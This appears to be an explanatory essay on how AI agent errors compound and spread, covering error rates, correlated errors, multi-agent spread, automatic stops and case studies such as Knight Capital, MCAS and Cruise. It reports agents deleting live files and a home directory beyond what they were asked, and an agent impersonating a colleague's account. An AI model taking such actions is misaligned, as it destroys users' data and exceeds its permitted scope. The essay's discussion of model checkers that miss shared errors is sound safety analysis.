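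The tasks that AI agents can finish have been getting longer quickly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that it will succeed half the time. METR published its latest results in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. The trend is more certain than the lengths. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in the human times changed the doubling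 time by less than 10%, but that a systematic error in those times, as large as the differences between people, would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that METR's data fitted well with a constant chance of failure for each minute a human would need to do the task. On that model, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. Ord gave up this view in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after a more flexible curve suggested that the failure rate declines during a task. For AI agents, the curve implied a drop of about a quarter each time the elapsed time doubles.

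The failure rate per step can seem to decline as tasks get longer, even when it is constant within every task, because tasks differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never fails on half of all tasks and has a 5% chance of failing at each step in the other half. It completes 80% of 10-step tasks, 68% of 20-step tasks, 56% of 40-step tasks and 51% of 80-step tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports somewhat similar results for GPT-5, which always succeeded on about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed on another third.

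Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proved that the usual curves can't rule out a failure rate that rises within a task. Running the same task several times provides more information. In Zhao's model, if the rate were constant within tasks, the horizon for succeeding four times out of four would be a quarter of the horizon for succeeding once. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which it was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4, which in this model means the rate rises.

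This inference holds only if the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short one. Zhao tested this in four experiments with two open reasoning models and found it false each time. When the task had twice as many steps, the models did worse on the first half than on the same steps in the shorter task. Much of the drop came from the longer lists in the prompt. So an agent can have a higher error rate from the start of a longer task, whether or not the rate then changes.

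Sinha and colleagues measured the error rate directly by giving models a list of words, each with a number, then naming one word per turn and asking for the running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of these models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on.

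To find out why, the researchers rewrote the models' earlier answers to contain more or fewer mistakes. The more mistakes a model's history contained, the more likely the model was to get turn 100 wrong. Larger models handled long histories better, but their own earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. This may be because language models learn to continue the pattern of a text, so a history full of wrong answers makes another wrong answer more likely.

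When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, earlier mistakes no longer made them less accurate, even at turn 100 with every previous answer wrong. In a separate test, which gave the models all the words at once, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while the largest models that answered without reasoning could add no more than six. Most agents now reason before acting, so mistakes that lead to more mistakes are probably less of a problem than they were. The experiment is less informative about false beliefs that each new round of reasoning takes for granted.

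### Scattered and systematic errors

Two agents with the same failure rate can do different kinds of damage if one makes the same mistake on every attempt and the other makes a different mistake each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of models' error is of each kind, using a standard formula from statistics:

Error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance is how much its answers scatter around their average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model fails in the same way every time and 1 if its failures have no consistent direction.

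The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety. The models usually attempted each question at least 30 times. The study also ran a more controlled test on small models trained to imitate an optimization algorithm.

In every setting, errors were less consistent on questions where the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so Hägele and colleagues also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were much less consistent than the shorter ones but about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but on the hardest questions they were no more consistent, and perhaps less.

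Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This fits a concern with mistakes, but bias and variance don't correspond exactly to wrong goals and false beliefs. A model that gives the same wrong answer to a science question 30 times shows bias, but the cause is probably a false belief. Error-incoherence is also the share of error due to variance, so it can rise while the total error falls.

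When random errors cancel out, they do less damage than systematic ones. If an agent makes 10,000 payments and each is $1 too high or too low at random, the total will typically be off by about $100. If every payment is $1 too high, the total is off by $10,000. But most damage doesn't cancel out. For example, if an agent deletes two files by mistake, both are lost.

For damage like that, shared errors have the same expected loss as independent ones but a different distribution. Suppose 1,000 companies each run a copy of an agent, and each copy has a 1% chance of deleting its company's live database. If the errors are independent, about ten companies lose their data. If all the copies share one false belief that has a 1% chance of leading to deletion, there is a 99% chance that no company loses its data and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

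Scattered errors are also easier to catch, because repeated attempts disagree. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to each question, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. They note that this is impractical for actions in the world, where it is usually impossible to reset the situation and try again. An agent can still draft several plans and compare them before acting.

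### What feedback can correct

Agents revise their plans when they get feedback, such as a failed test or a missing file, but in the *p*ᵗ model every mistake is permanent. To see how much feedback helps, suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance at each step of forming a false belief that makes its work useless until it notices the error. The table gives the average number of steps it spends under such a belief.

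| Length of task | If it never notices | If it has a 10% chance of noticing at each step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 steps | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 steps | 368 | 9.8 |
| 10,000 steps | 9,001 | 99 |

With feedback, each false belief lasts about ten steps however long the task is. The damage from one mistake therefore stays bounded, as it does in DAgger's limit when *u* is small. A longer task would still contain more errors, but feedback this good would stop them from compounding, so wasted work would grow only in proportion to the task's length.

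Agents don't always use the feedback they get. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude trace the origins of 95 failures in multi-agent systems. The first error typically occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, evidence against the error appeared before the failure, but in 88% of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the error. The study included only failed runs, so these figures don't measure how often agents recover.

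Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent that, in a simulated company, had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. The silence was evidence that something had gone wrong, but an agent that believes it has asked the right person can easily attribute it to a slow colleague.

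Feedback can fail to correct a false belief when that belief also affects how the agent interprets the feedback. Suppose an agent is 99% sure that a live database is a disposable copy, and then sees new orders arriving. If it thinks copies receive orders a thousandth as often as live databases do, its confidence should fall to about 9%. If it thinks test systems generate fake orders as often as live databases receive real ones, its confidence should stay at 99%, however many orders arrive. Claude agents that mistook the real internet for a simulation had this kind of belief.

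Feedback is also weaker when nobody can check the work quickly. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in METR's latest results, models did worse on tasks that depend on judgment than on coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff found none of the designs useful. An agent doing such work may go on for a long time without any sign that an early assumption was wrong.

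Even a quick correction can come too late if an early step was irreversible. If an agent deletes a live database at step 3 of 1,000 and discovers its mistake at step 4, it can save the rest of the task, but it can't recover the customers' data without a backup. Wang, Wen and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the error came from a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Restoring an agent also doesn't undo messages it has sent or payments it has made.

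## Connected systems and fast execution

Connections between systems and fast execution can both raise *s*, the loss per error, because an error can reach other systems, or an agent can act on it thousands of times, before feedback can contain it. In both cases, the damage depends on how far the error spreads before someone stops it.

### How far an error spreads

Suppose an agent enters the wrong delivery date in a shared calendar. Other agents use the date to book trucks and staff, and further agents rely on those bookings. If each corrupted output corrupts *R* others on average, the first error leads to *R* more, which lead to *R*² more, and so on. When *R* is below 1, the total, counting the first error, is

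1 + *R* + *R*² + *R*³ + … = 1/(1 − *R*)

This comes to 2 when *R* is 0.5 and 10 when *R* is 0.9. When *R* is 1 or more, the sum has no limit, so the error can keep spreading until there are no more systems to corrupt or someone stops it.

*R* is the number of systems that use each output, multiplied by the chance that each of them repeats an error in it. If ten systems use each output and each has a 5% chance of repeating an error, *R* is 0.5 and an error corrupts two outputs on average. With eighteen systems, *R* is 0.9. With twenty, it reaches 1 and the average number of corrupted outputs has no upper limit, even though each system's chance of repeating an error is still 5%.

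Speed determines how many rounds of copying take place before anyone intervenes:

| *R* | Corrupted outputs after 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | If nobody intervenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.75 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 10 |
| 1 | 3 | 11 | no limit |
| 2 | 7 | 2,047 | no limit |

If a person needs ten minutes to stop an error, agents that take five minutes to act on each other's outputs complete two rounds in that time, and agents that take one minute complete ten. The faster agents do only slightly more damage than the slower ones if *R* is 0.5, but almost 300 times as much if *R* is 2.

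The sociologist Charles Perrow made a related argument about industrial accidents in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which grew out of his work on the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. Perrow classified systems by how complex their interactions are and how tightly their parts are coupled. Interactions are complex if parts can affect one another in ways that designers didn't foresee and operators can't easily see. Coupling is tight if a change in one part quickly affects others, with little slack or time to intervene. A dam is tightly coupled but its parts interact predictably, while a university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely shuts down another. Perrow argued that systems with both complex interactions and tight coupling, such as nuclear plants, will eventually have accidents in which small failures combine, however careful their operators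 are. Adding safety devices may not prevent this, because each device is another part that can interact with the rest.

In the table's terms, tight coupling shortens each round. Complexity makes errors take longer to notice and makes *R* hard to estimate in advance because nobody has a full list of the connections.

The main objection to Perrow's theory is that some organizations run complex, tightly coupled systems for years with very few serious accidents. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, of the University of California, Berkeley, studied several of them, including air traffic control and US Navy aircraft carriers. They credited the good record to constant training, overlapping checks and a culture in which even junior sailors could halt flight operations. The dispute is hard to settle because there is no agreed way to measure complexity or coupling, and a long safe record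 could mean that the accident hasn't happened yet. But the practices the Berkeley group admired depend on people having time to react, which fast agents may not give them.

### Errors in teams of agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, fitted a model of this kind to teams of language-model agents. They planted a false claim in a team's messages and tracked how many agents came to repeat it or rely on it. In each round, an agent that reads a colleague's message containing the claim adopts it with probability *β*, and an agent that already holds the claim drops it with probability *δ*. If every agent reads *k* others, the claim initially spreads when

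*βk* > *δ*

An agent holds the claim for 1/*δ* rounds on average and passes it to about *βk* others in each, so *R* is roughly *βk*/*δ*. In teams whose members all exchanged messages, the best fit was *β* = 0.37 and *δ* = 0.025. That gives an *R* of about 15 even if each agent reads only one colleague, and in the model 98% of agents held the claim by the end. In teams organized around a central agent, *δ* was zero, so agents never dropped the claim, and it reached all of them. In two layered designs, it reached 82% and 92% of agents.

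These figures probably overstate how far agents' own mistakes would spread. The researchers planted the claim, and an agent that can test a claim against a file or a database may drop it much sooner. The threshold can also miss some spread in a team where messages travel in only one direction. The general version of the formula predicts no growth there, but the first agent's error can still reach the last agent.

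The calculation is simpler when agents work separately on parts of a task and a final step combines their results. If each agent errs independently with probability *p*, and any uncaught error ruins the result, a team of *n* agents without checks fails with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This is at most *n* times the failure rate of one agent, a limit that *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) gives for such teams. Ten agents that each err 2% of the time fail as a team 18% of the time, or 4.9% of the time if a coordinator catches three-quarters of the errors.

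*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team on six sets of tasks, including web browsing, financial analysis and software repair. The ratio of team failures to single-agent failures was only about 1.1 to 1.3. The paper also reports that errors grew 17.2-fold in teams whose members worked without checking one another, and 4.4-fold in teams with a coordinator. These factors look far larger than this limit allows, but they estimate how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate caused, based on the text the agents produced. They can't be ratios of failure rates, because the single agents already failed 53% of the time.

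Single agents succeeded at 47% of tasks and unchecked teams at 37%. With checking, teams did about as well as single agents, succeeding at 46% of tasks when they had a coordinator and 48% when they debated their answers. Teams with some form of checking made 22.7% fewer factual errors on average than single agents, and unchecked teams made 4.6% more. The spread of errors may not fully explain the unchecked teams' poor result, because Kim and colleagues gave each team the same total amount of reasoning as a single agent, which left less for each member. In their statistical analysis, the amplification factor also did not significantly predict performance once they controlled for other measures of coordination.

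### Many copies of one model

Errors can also appear in many places at once without spreading, if the same model runs in all of them. In the earlier example of 1,000 companies, sharing an error left the expected number of failures unchanged but made them all happen together.

Expected damage can still differ between independent and shared errors. Suppose each of 1,000 companies has an agent with a 0.1% chance of wiping its records today, so one failure is expected in either case. All the companies rely on one repair firm, which can restore 20 of them a day, and each loses $10,000 for every day it waits. If the errors are independent, the firm restores any failed company within a day, so the expected damage is about $10,000. If all 1,000 companies fail together, the last ones wait 50 days and the total damage is $255 million. At a 0.1% chance, the expected damage is $255,000, about 25 times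 as much. Shared errors therefore raise *s* wherever the victims depend on the same help to recover.

Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, even when different companies make them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) looked at cases where two models both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly. In a comparison of 71 models, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while picking at random among the wrong answers would give 33%. In another set of 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, against 13% at random. Models from the same company agreed more, as did more accurate models, even those from different companies with different designs. Some of the agreement between accurate models may come from mistakes in the answer key, since both should give the correct answer and be marked wrong when the key is incorrect.

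Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much shared errors weaken a panel of models that vote. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, and Kohli compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. If *k* models have an average correlation *c* between their errors, they carry as much information as

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*c*)

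independent models. With nine models and a measured correlation of 0.39, this is 2.2, and adding any number of similar models would raise it only to 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when independent errors would have produced less than one such case. When the panel was unanimous, it was still wrong 9% of the time. Many of the items were ones that people also disagreed about, so the panel would probably do better on plain facts.

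Correlations between pairs of models can understate the risk that all the models fail together. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 models and found that on open-ended questions about math, code and science, all of them were wrong at once 2.5 to 8.3 times as often as the pairwise correlations implied. On multiple-choice questions, at least one model was nearly always right, perhaps because some will guess correctly when there are few options.

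Shared errors matter most when one model checks another. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show that if two models accept false claims with probabilities *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of *c*, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *c*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

If two models have the same error rate *p* and their errors have correlation *c*, the second model also makes a share *p* + *c*(1 − *p*) of the first model's errors. When the second model is the only check on the first, this share is *a*, the share of errors that go uncaught. Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.25 between models' text answers.

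| Error rate of each model | Uncaught share if errors are independent | Uncaught share with a correlation of 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 20% | 40% |
| 1% | 1% | 26% |
| 0.1% | 0.1% | 25% |

Better models would also be much better checkers if their errors were independent, but if the correlation between errors stayed constant, checkers would still miss at least 25% of errors, however accurate the models became. The correlation may change as models improve, but the results of Kim, Garg and colleagues give no reason to expect it to fall.

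Choosing a checker from a different model family helped little in tests by Gorbett and colleagues, which read the models' internal activity instead of their answers. Pairs from different families had a correlation of 0.26, compared with 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another way of reading the activity, it was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%. At these high error rates, each model's accuracy matters about as much as the difference between the models.

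These studies all gave every model the same questions. Copies of an agent in different companies work with different files and instructions, so their false beliefs should usually be less alike. They could still share a false belief after a change that reaches all of them at once, such as an update to a popular tool that makes live databases look like test databases.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

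Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power and storage to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, its database service DynamoDB failed in northern Virginia, causing 14 and a half hours of disruption. The cause was ordinary automation rather than an AI agent, but the automation acted on outdated information about its surroundings, as AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes.

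Other computers find DynamoDB through the domain name system, the internet's address book. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, independently apply the latest plan. Each checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the current one.

That night, one Enactor ran into unusually long delays. While it kept retrying, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor put one into effect. The first Enactor's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the newer plan with its own, much older one. The second Enactor, which had begun deleting old plans, then deleted this one even though it was now in use. This removed all of DynamoDB's addresses for the region, and the automation couldn't restore them.

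Engineers identified the problem after 50 minutes and restored all the addresses after 2 hours and 37 minutes. Most of the disruption came later, in services that depended on DynamoDB. EC2, which rents out virtual servers, manages its physical machines through temporary leases, and it couldn't renew them without DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, so many machines needed new leases that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each failed attempt added to the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers cleared the backlog by restricting new work and restarting machines, which took until 5:28 a.m.

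New servers then went into service before their network settings were ready. Automatic health checks registered this as a fault in the load balancers, which distribute traffic among servers, and repeatedly removed working equipment from service and restored it. The extra strain triggered an automatic failover that removed more capacity. Engineers restored the capacity at 9:36 a.m. by turning the failover off.

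AWS designed its support site to bypass an account-data system if that system stopped responding. Instead, the system returned invalid data, so the safeguard failed and the site locked out legitimate customers. The same kind of safeguard would miss most world-model errors, because a system with such an error usually gives a wrong response and doesn't stop responding.

The effects reached well beyond Amazon. heise online's *AWS Outage* reports that the messaging app Signal was down for hours. But some customers were protected because their systems depended less on the parts that failed. Virtual servers that were already running kept working, and companies with copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies.

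The formula 1/(1 − *R*) would have been a poor guide to this outage because *R* is an average, and a failure in a service that many others depend on can do far more damage than average. Perrow's theory fits better, since the services affected one another in ways that engineers had no procedure for, and some of the safeguards made the outage worse. Most of the delay came after engineers had fixed the original error, so stopping an error quickly may not be enough once other systems have reacted to it.

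### The time it takes to stop an error

When an agent keeps repeating an error, the damage is

Damage = rate × (time to notice + time to stop)

up to the total at stake. An agent that does $100 of damage a second does $30,000 of damage if a person takes five minutes to notice and stop it. If the agent works ten times as fast and the person doesn't, the damage is $300,000.

On August 1, 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about 10% of trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million because of an error that lasted about 45 minutes. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes what happened. A technician had installed new software on only seven of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. On the eighth, the new type of order activated old code that Knight had stopped using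 in 2003. That code had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had since moved the counter, so the server kept sending more orders as if none had been filled. Another part of Knight's system had registered the orders as complete, but that information never reached the server.

Knight's system made over 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, or about 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell. It lost an average of about $10 million a minute during the error.

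Knight could have noticed the problem before the market opened at 9:30. From about 8:01 a.m., its systems sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the old code, but nobody acted on them. When the market opened, senior staff saw large positions building up in one account, so most of the 45 minutes went into finding the cause and stopping it while the system kept trading. In one attempted fix, staff removed the new software from the seven servers that had it, which made the problem worse by activating the old code on those servers too.

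The account had a limit of $2 million, but Knight hadn't connected that limit to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at the limit could have acted within about a second. The SEC concluded that without such controls, speed can turn "an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

In the Flash Crash of May 6, 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered in about half an hour. According to a joint report by the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a fund company had started an automated program to sell 75,000 stock-index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price. This rule would be sensible if heavy trading meant there were plenty of buyers, but much of the trading came from high-frequency firms passing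 the same contracts back and forth. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts and bought only about 200 more than they sold. The program responded to the rising volume by selling faster.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the futures for five seconds. Prices steadied and then began to recover. No one can know what would have happened without the pause, and the cause of the crash is still disputed. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing deceptive orders, which US authorities said had contributed to the crash.

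Regulators then made pauses more common. From June 2010, exchanges had to pause trading in any large company's stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In 2013 they began replacing this rule with moving price limits. Exchanges now block trades outside the limits, and pause trading in a stock for five minutes if its price stays at a limit for 15 seconds. These rules don't require anyone to work out why a price is moving, so trading can stop long before a person could act.

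A coding agent may have made a similar high-speed error in September 2026. A developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, and reports of the incident, including TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine*, are based on the developer's account.

According to InternetUA's *Я щось зламав* ("I broke something", 2026), the developer had asked the agent to make fixes and test them on copies, without touching the working files. Ten of the eleven tasks went well. The last was to rebuild a test environment containing 614 Windows folders that were really pointers to the live files. The agent didn't recognize them as pointers, so when it cleared out the test environment, it followed them and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also destroyed the saved history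 that the developer would have needed to recover those files. According to Developpez.com's *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, the cause was a clean-up script that the agent had written.

If the account is accurate, this was a clear world-model error. The agent meant to delete about 7,300 files and was wrong about what the folders were. The script deleted roughly 470 live files a second, so stopping it after ten seconds would have saved about 90% of the live files. Deleting the files one at a time would also have given the agent thousands of chances to notice something odd, but with a script it made one decision and saw the result only when the script had finished. Fast execution can therefore increase the loss per error without adding any decisions.

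### Automatic stops

Monitors and automatic stops also run at machine speed, so a faster agent does not necessarily do more damage. If a stop acts after a fixed number of actions, the damage is at most that number times the loss per action, however fast the agent works. Speed raises the damage when people have to stop the agent, or when an automatic stop takes a fixed time to react.

The cases above offer some evidence for this reply. Knight's account limit would have worked within about a second if Knight had connected it, and the five-second pause in 2010 came just before prices recovered. After its outage, AWS planned a "velocity control" to limit how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Xie and colleagues built a system that traces where each claim in a team of agents came from and intervenes when an error starts to spread. It kept errors out of the final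 result in at least 89% of runs.

The best stops rely on something that the agent's false belief doesn't affect. Knight's limit was based on the actual size of its positions, regardless of the server's error about its orders. AWS's health checks relied on outdated network settings, so they removed working equipment. In the developer's case, a rule against deleting anything outside the test environment might have failed because the pointers were inside it, but a limit on the number of deletions would have worked whether or not the pointers were recognized.

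A limit also has to be high enough for legitimate work to finish. The developer's clean-up required about 7,300 deletions, so a limit of 1,000 would have interrupted it even if it had gone correctly. A limit of 10,000 would have let the correct job finish and stopped the mistaken one after about 19 seconds, by which point it could have deleted up to 10,000 live files. Automatic stops can keep speed from adding to the damage, but an agent trusted with jobs ten times as large would need a limit ten times as high, and an error could then do ten times the damage before the stop took effect.

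Stopping too readily can also do harm in a tightly coupled system, because other parts have to react to each stop. On August 24, 2015, the price limits introduced after the Flash Crash paused trading nearly 1,300 times in 471 stocks and funds. With so many shares on hold, traders struggled to value the funds that held them, which made the turmoil worse.

Stopping an agent doesn't help if its first action does all the damage. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* describes an agent that mistook a developer's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it. An agent can also send confidential records to the wrong customer, or a large payment to the wrong account, in a single action. The full loss has already happened by the time anyone notices, and an agent that works a hundred times more slowly does the same harm. A delay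 helps only if it comes between the decision and the action, as when a bank holds a large transfer for an hour, and if someone uses that time to check the fact the agent got wrong.

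## What accident and incident records show

Accidents can show whether the same error does more damage when a system has more authority, but only if investigators can work out what the system got wrong and what else it could have done. In two well-documented cases, involving an airliner and a robotaxi, software acted on incorrect information about its surroundings, and investigators could reconstruct what it did from detailed recordings. Neither system ran on a language model. Collections of AI agent incidents cover far more cases, but usually with much less evidence about each.

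### Boeing's MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX has a program called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushes the plane's nose down when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too high. It does this by tilting the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a single sensor on each plane led MCAS to push down the noses of two planes shortly after takeoff. Both crashed, killing 346 people.

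Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. Gates, Miletich and colleagues, of the *Seattle Times*, report that Boeing first told regulators in a safety document that MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, out of a physical maximum of just under 5 degrees. AVweb's *Boeing Made MAX MCAS More Aggressive In Late Development* reports that the finished software allowed 2.5 degrees. AirInsight quotes the same figure from KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian investigators' final report on the first crash. Boeing raised the limit after flight tests showed that preventing a stall took a larger movement, and it also let MCAS act at lower speeds.

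One false reading could therefore move the stabilizer about four times as far as before. This is close to a natural test of whether the same error does more damage with greater reach, but the redesign also made errors more likely. AVweb reports that the original design used several kinds of sensor, including accelerometers, to prevent MCAS from activating by mistake. The redesign relied mainly on one angle-of-attack sensor. With the original design, MCAS might not have activated on the two flights that crashed. The redesign probably raised both *e* and *s*, and the crashes can't show how much each contributed.

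Degrees of movement are also an imperfect measure of reach, because a small movement has a larger effect at high speed. An FAA spokesman quoted in AVweb's *FAA Oversight Of MAX MCAS Changes Questioned* said the change did not trigger another safety assessment because it didn't affect high-speed cruising, which the agency considered the most critical phase of flight. But the weaker version may already have been dangerous. In a 2012 simulator test, more than three years before Boeing's managers approved the redesign, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

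Repetition may have mattered as much as the size of each movement. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's review of the plane (FAA, 2020), each command moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount from its current position. When a pilot corrected the movement with a switch and then let go, MCAS reset and pushed the nose down again five seconds later. The 2.5-degree limit applied to each activation, not to the total. Two full activations with almost no correction would bring the stabilizer close to its physical maximum, while it would take about eight activations of 0.6 degrees each. MCAS activated more than 20 times on Lion Air Flight 610, the first flight that crashed.

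Boeing relied on pilots to stop an unwanted activation and, following FAA guidance, assumed they would respond within three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had also rated the hazard as less than severe, so it didn't test the full 2.5 degrees or repeated activations in a simulator. Most pilots had never heard of MCAS. In March 2016, on the day managers approved the redesign, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight manual, and an official who didn't know about the redesign agreed. The alert for disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors worked only on planes with an optional display.

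The closest thing to a controlled comparison is the flight that the same Lion Air plane made the day before it crashed. One sensor's reading differed by 21 degrees from that of the sensor on the other side, which set off the same series of events, according to Anchorage Daily News' *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design* (2019). That crew, helped by a third pilot riding in the cockpit, switched off the motor that moved the stabilizer and landed safely. The next day's crew did not switch it off, and all 189 people on board died. The sensor error and the authority of MCAS were the same on both flights, so the difference in outcome depended mostly on whether anyone stopped MCAS, which is *a* in the damage formula. Investigators also found serious failings in the airline's maintenance and in the regulator's certification of the plane, according to Los Angeles Times'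 *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019).

The changes that the FAA required before the plane could fly again addressed every term in the formula:

| Change | Main term it lowers |
| --- | --- |
| MCAS uses both angle-of-attack sensors, so one faulty sensor can't activate it | *e* |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high | *n* |
| MCAS stops moving the stabilizer while pilots can still control the plane's pitch | *s* |
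| Every plane warns pilots if the sensors disagree, and pilots get new procedures and training | *a* |

Of these, only the limit on movement would still protect the plane if both sensors were wrong in the same way and the pilots reacted slowly. The FAA also required that safe flight after a stabilizer failure no longer depend on how quickly the crew followed a procedure.

### The Cruise robotaxi

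On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked too late, hit her at 18.6 miles per hour, ran over her and stopped. About a twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet.

Cruise (2024) published a report it had commissioned from a law firm, which included a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent found that the car had misjudged the type of impact. The car's software estimated where it had been hit from the positions of nearby objects just before the collision. At that moment the laser sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

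The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over into the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but the lane's edge was mislabeled on its map, so the software didn't recognize the spot as a place to stop. If the software had correctly identified either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Both false beliefs would have been harmless if the car had followed a simpler rule of staying still after any collision until a person had checked the scene. Koopman (2024) argues for a brief wait of this kind in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Cruise's remote assistants connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but by then it was already pulling over. One of them had seen the pedestrian land on the hood. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would not have driven on without finding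 out what had happened.

Staying still can also cause harm, because a stopped car blocks traffic and another vehicle may hit it. Cruise had drawn heavy criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests this may have influenced the design. But dragging a person is far worse than stopping unnecessarily. Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $500 in delay and added risk, and dragging a person costs $5 million. Pulling over is then worthwhile only if the chance that someone is under the car is below 1 in 10,000. If the software wrongly rules this out once in every thousand collisions, the car should stay still, even though the software is nearly always right.

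Because the car could pull over, an ability Cruise had added for safety, its misjudgment made the injury much worse. Another ability limited the harm. The pedestrian's body interfered with one of the wheels, and the software detected that the wheels were turning at different speeds and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet. This check worked even though the car never detected that anyone was underneath it.

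Unlike most incident records, Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimates how often the error would recur. It says the fault could lead to a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Cruise's cars had driven a little over 5 million miles by the time of the accident. The estimate implies a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision by then, so either Cruise was unlucky or its estimate was too optimistic. At the estimated rates, a fleet that drove 100 million miles a year with the same software would average one to ten of these collisions annually, so the damage would grow through *n* alone.

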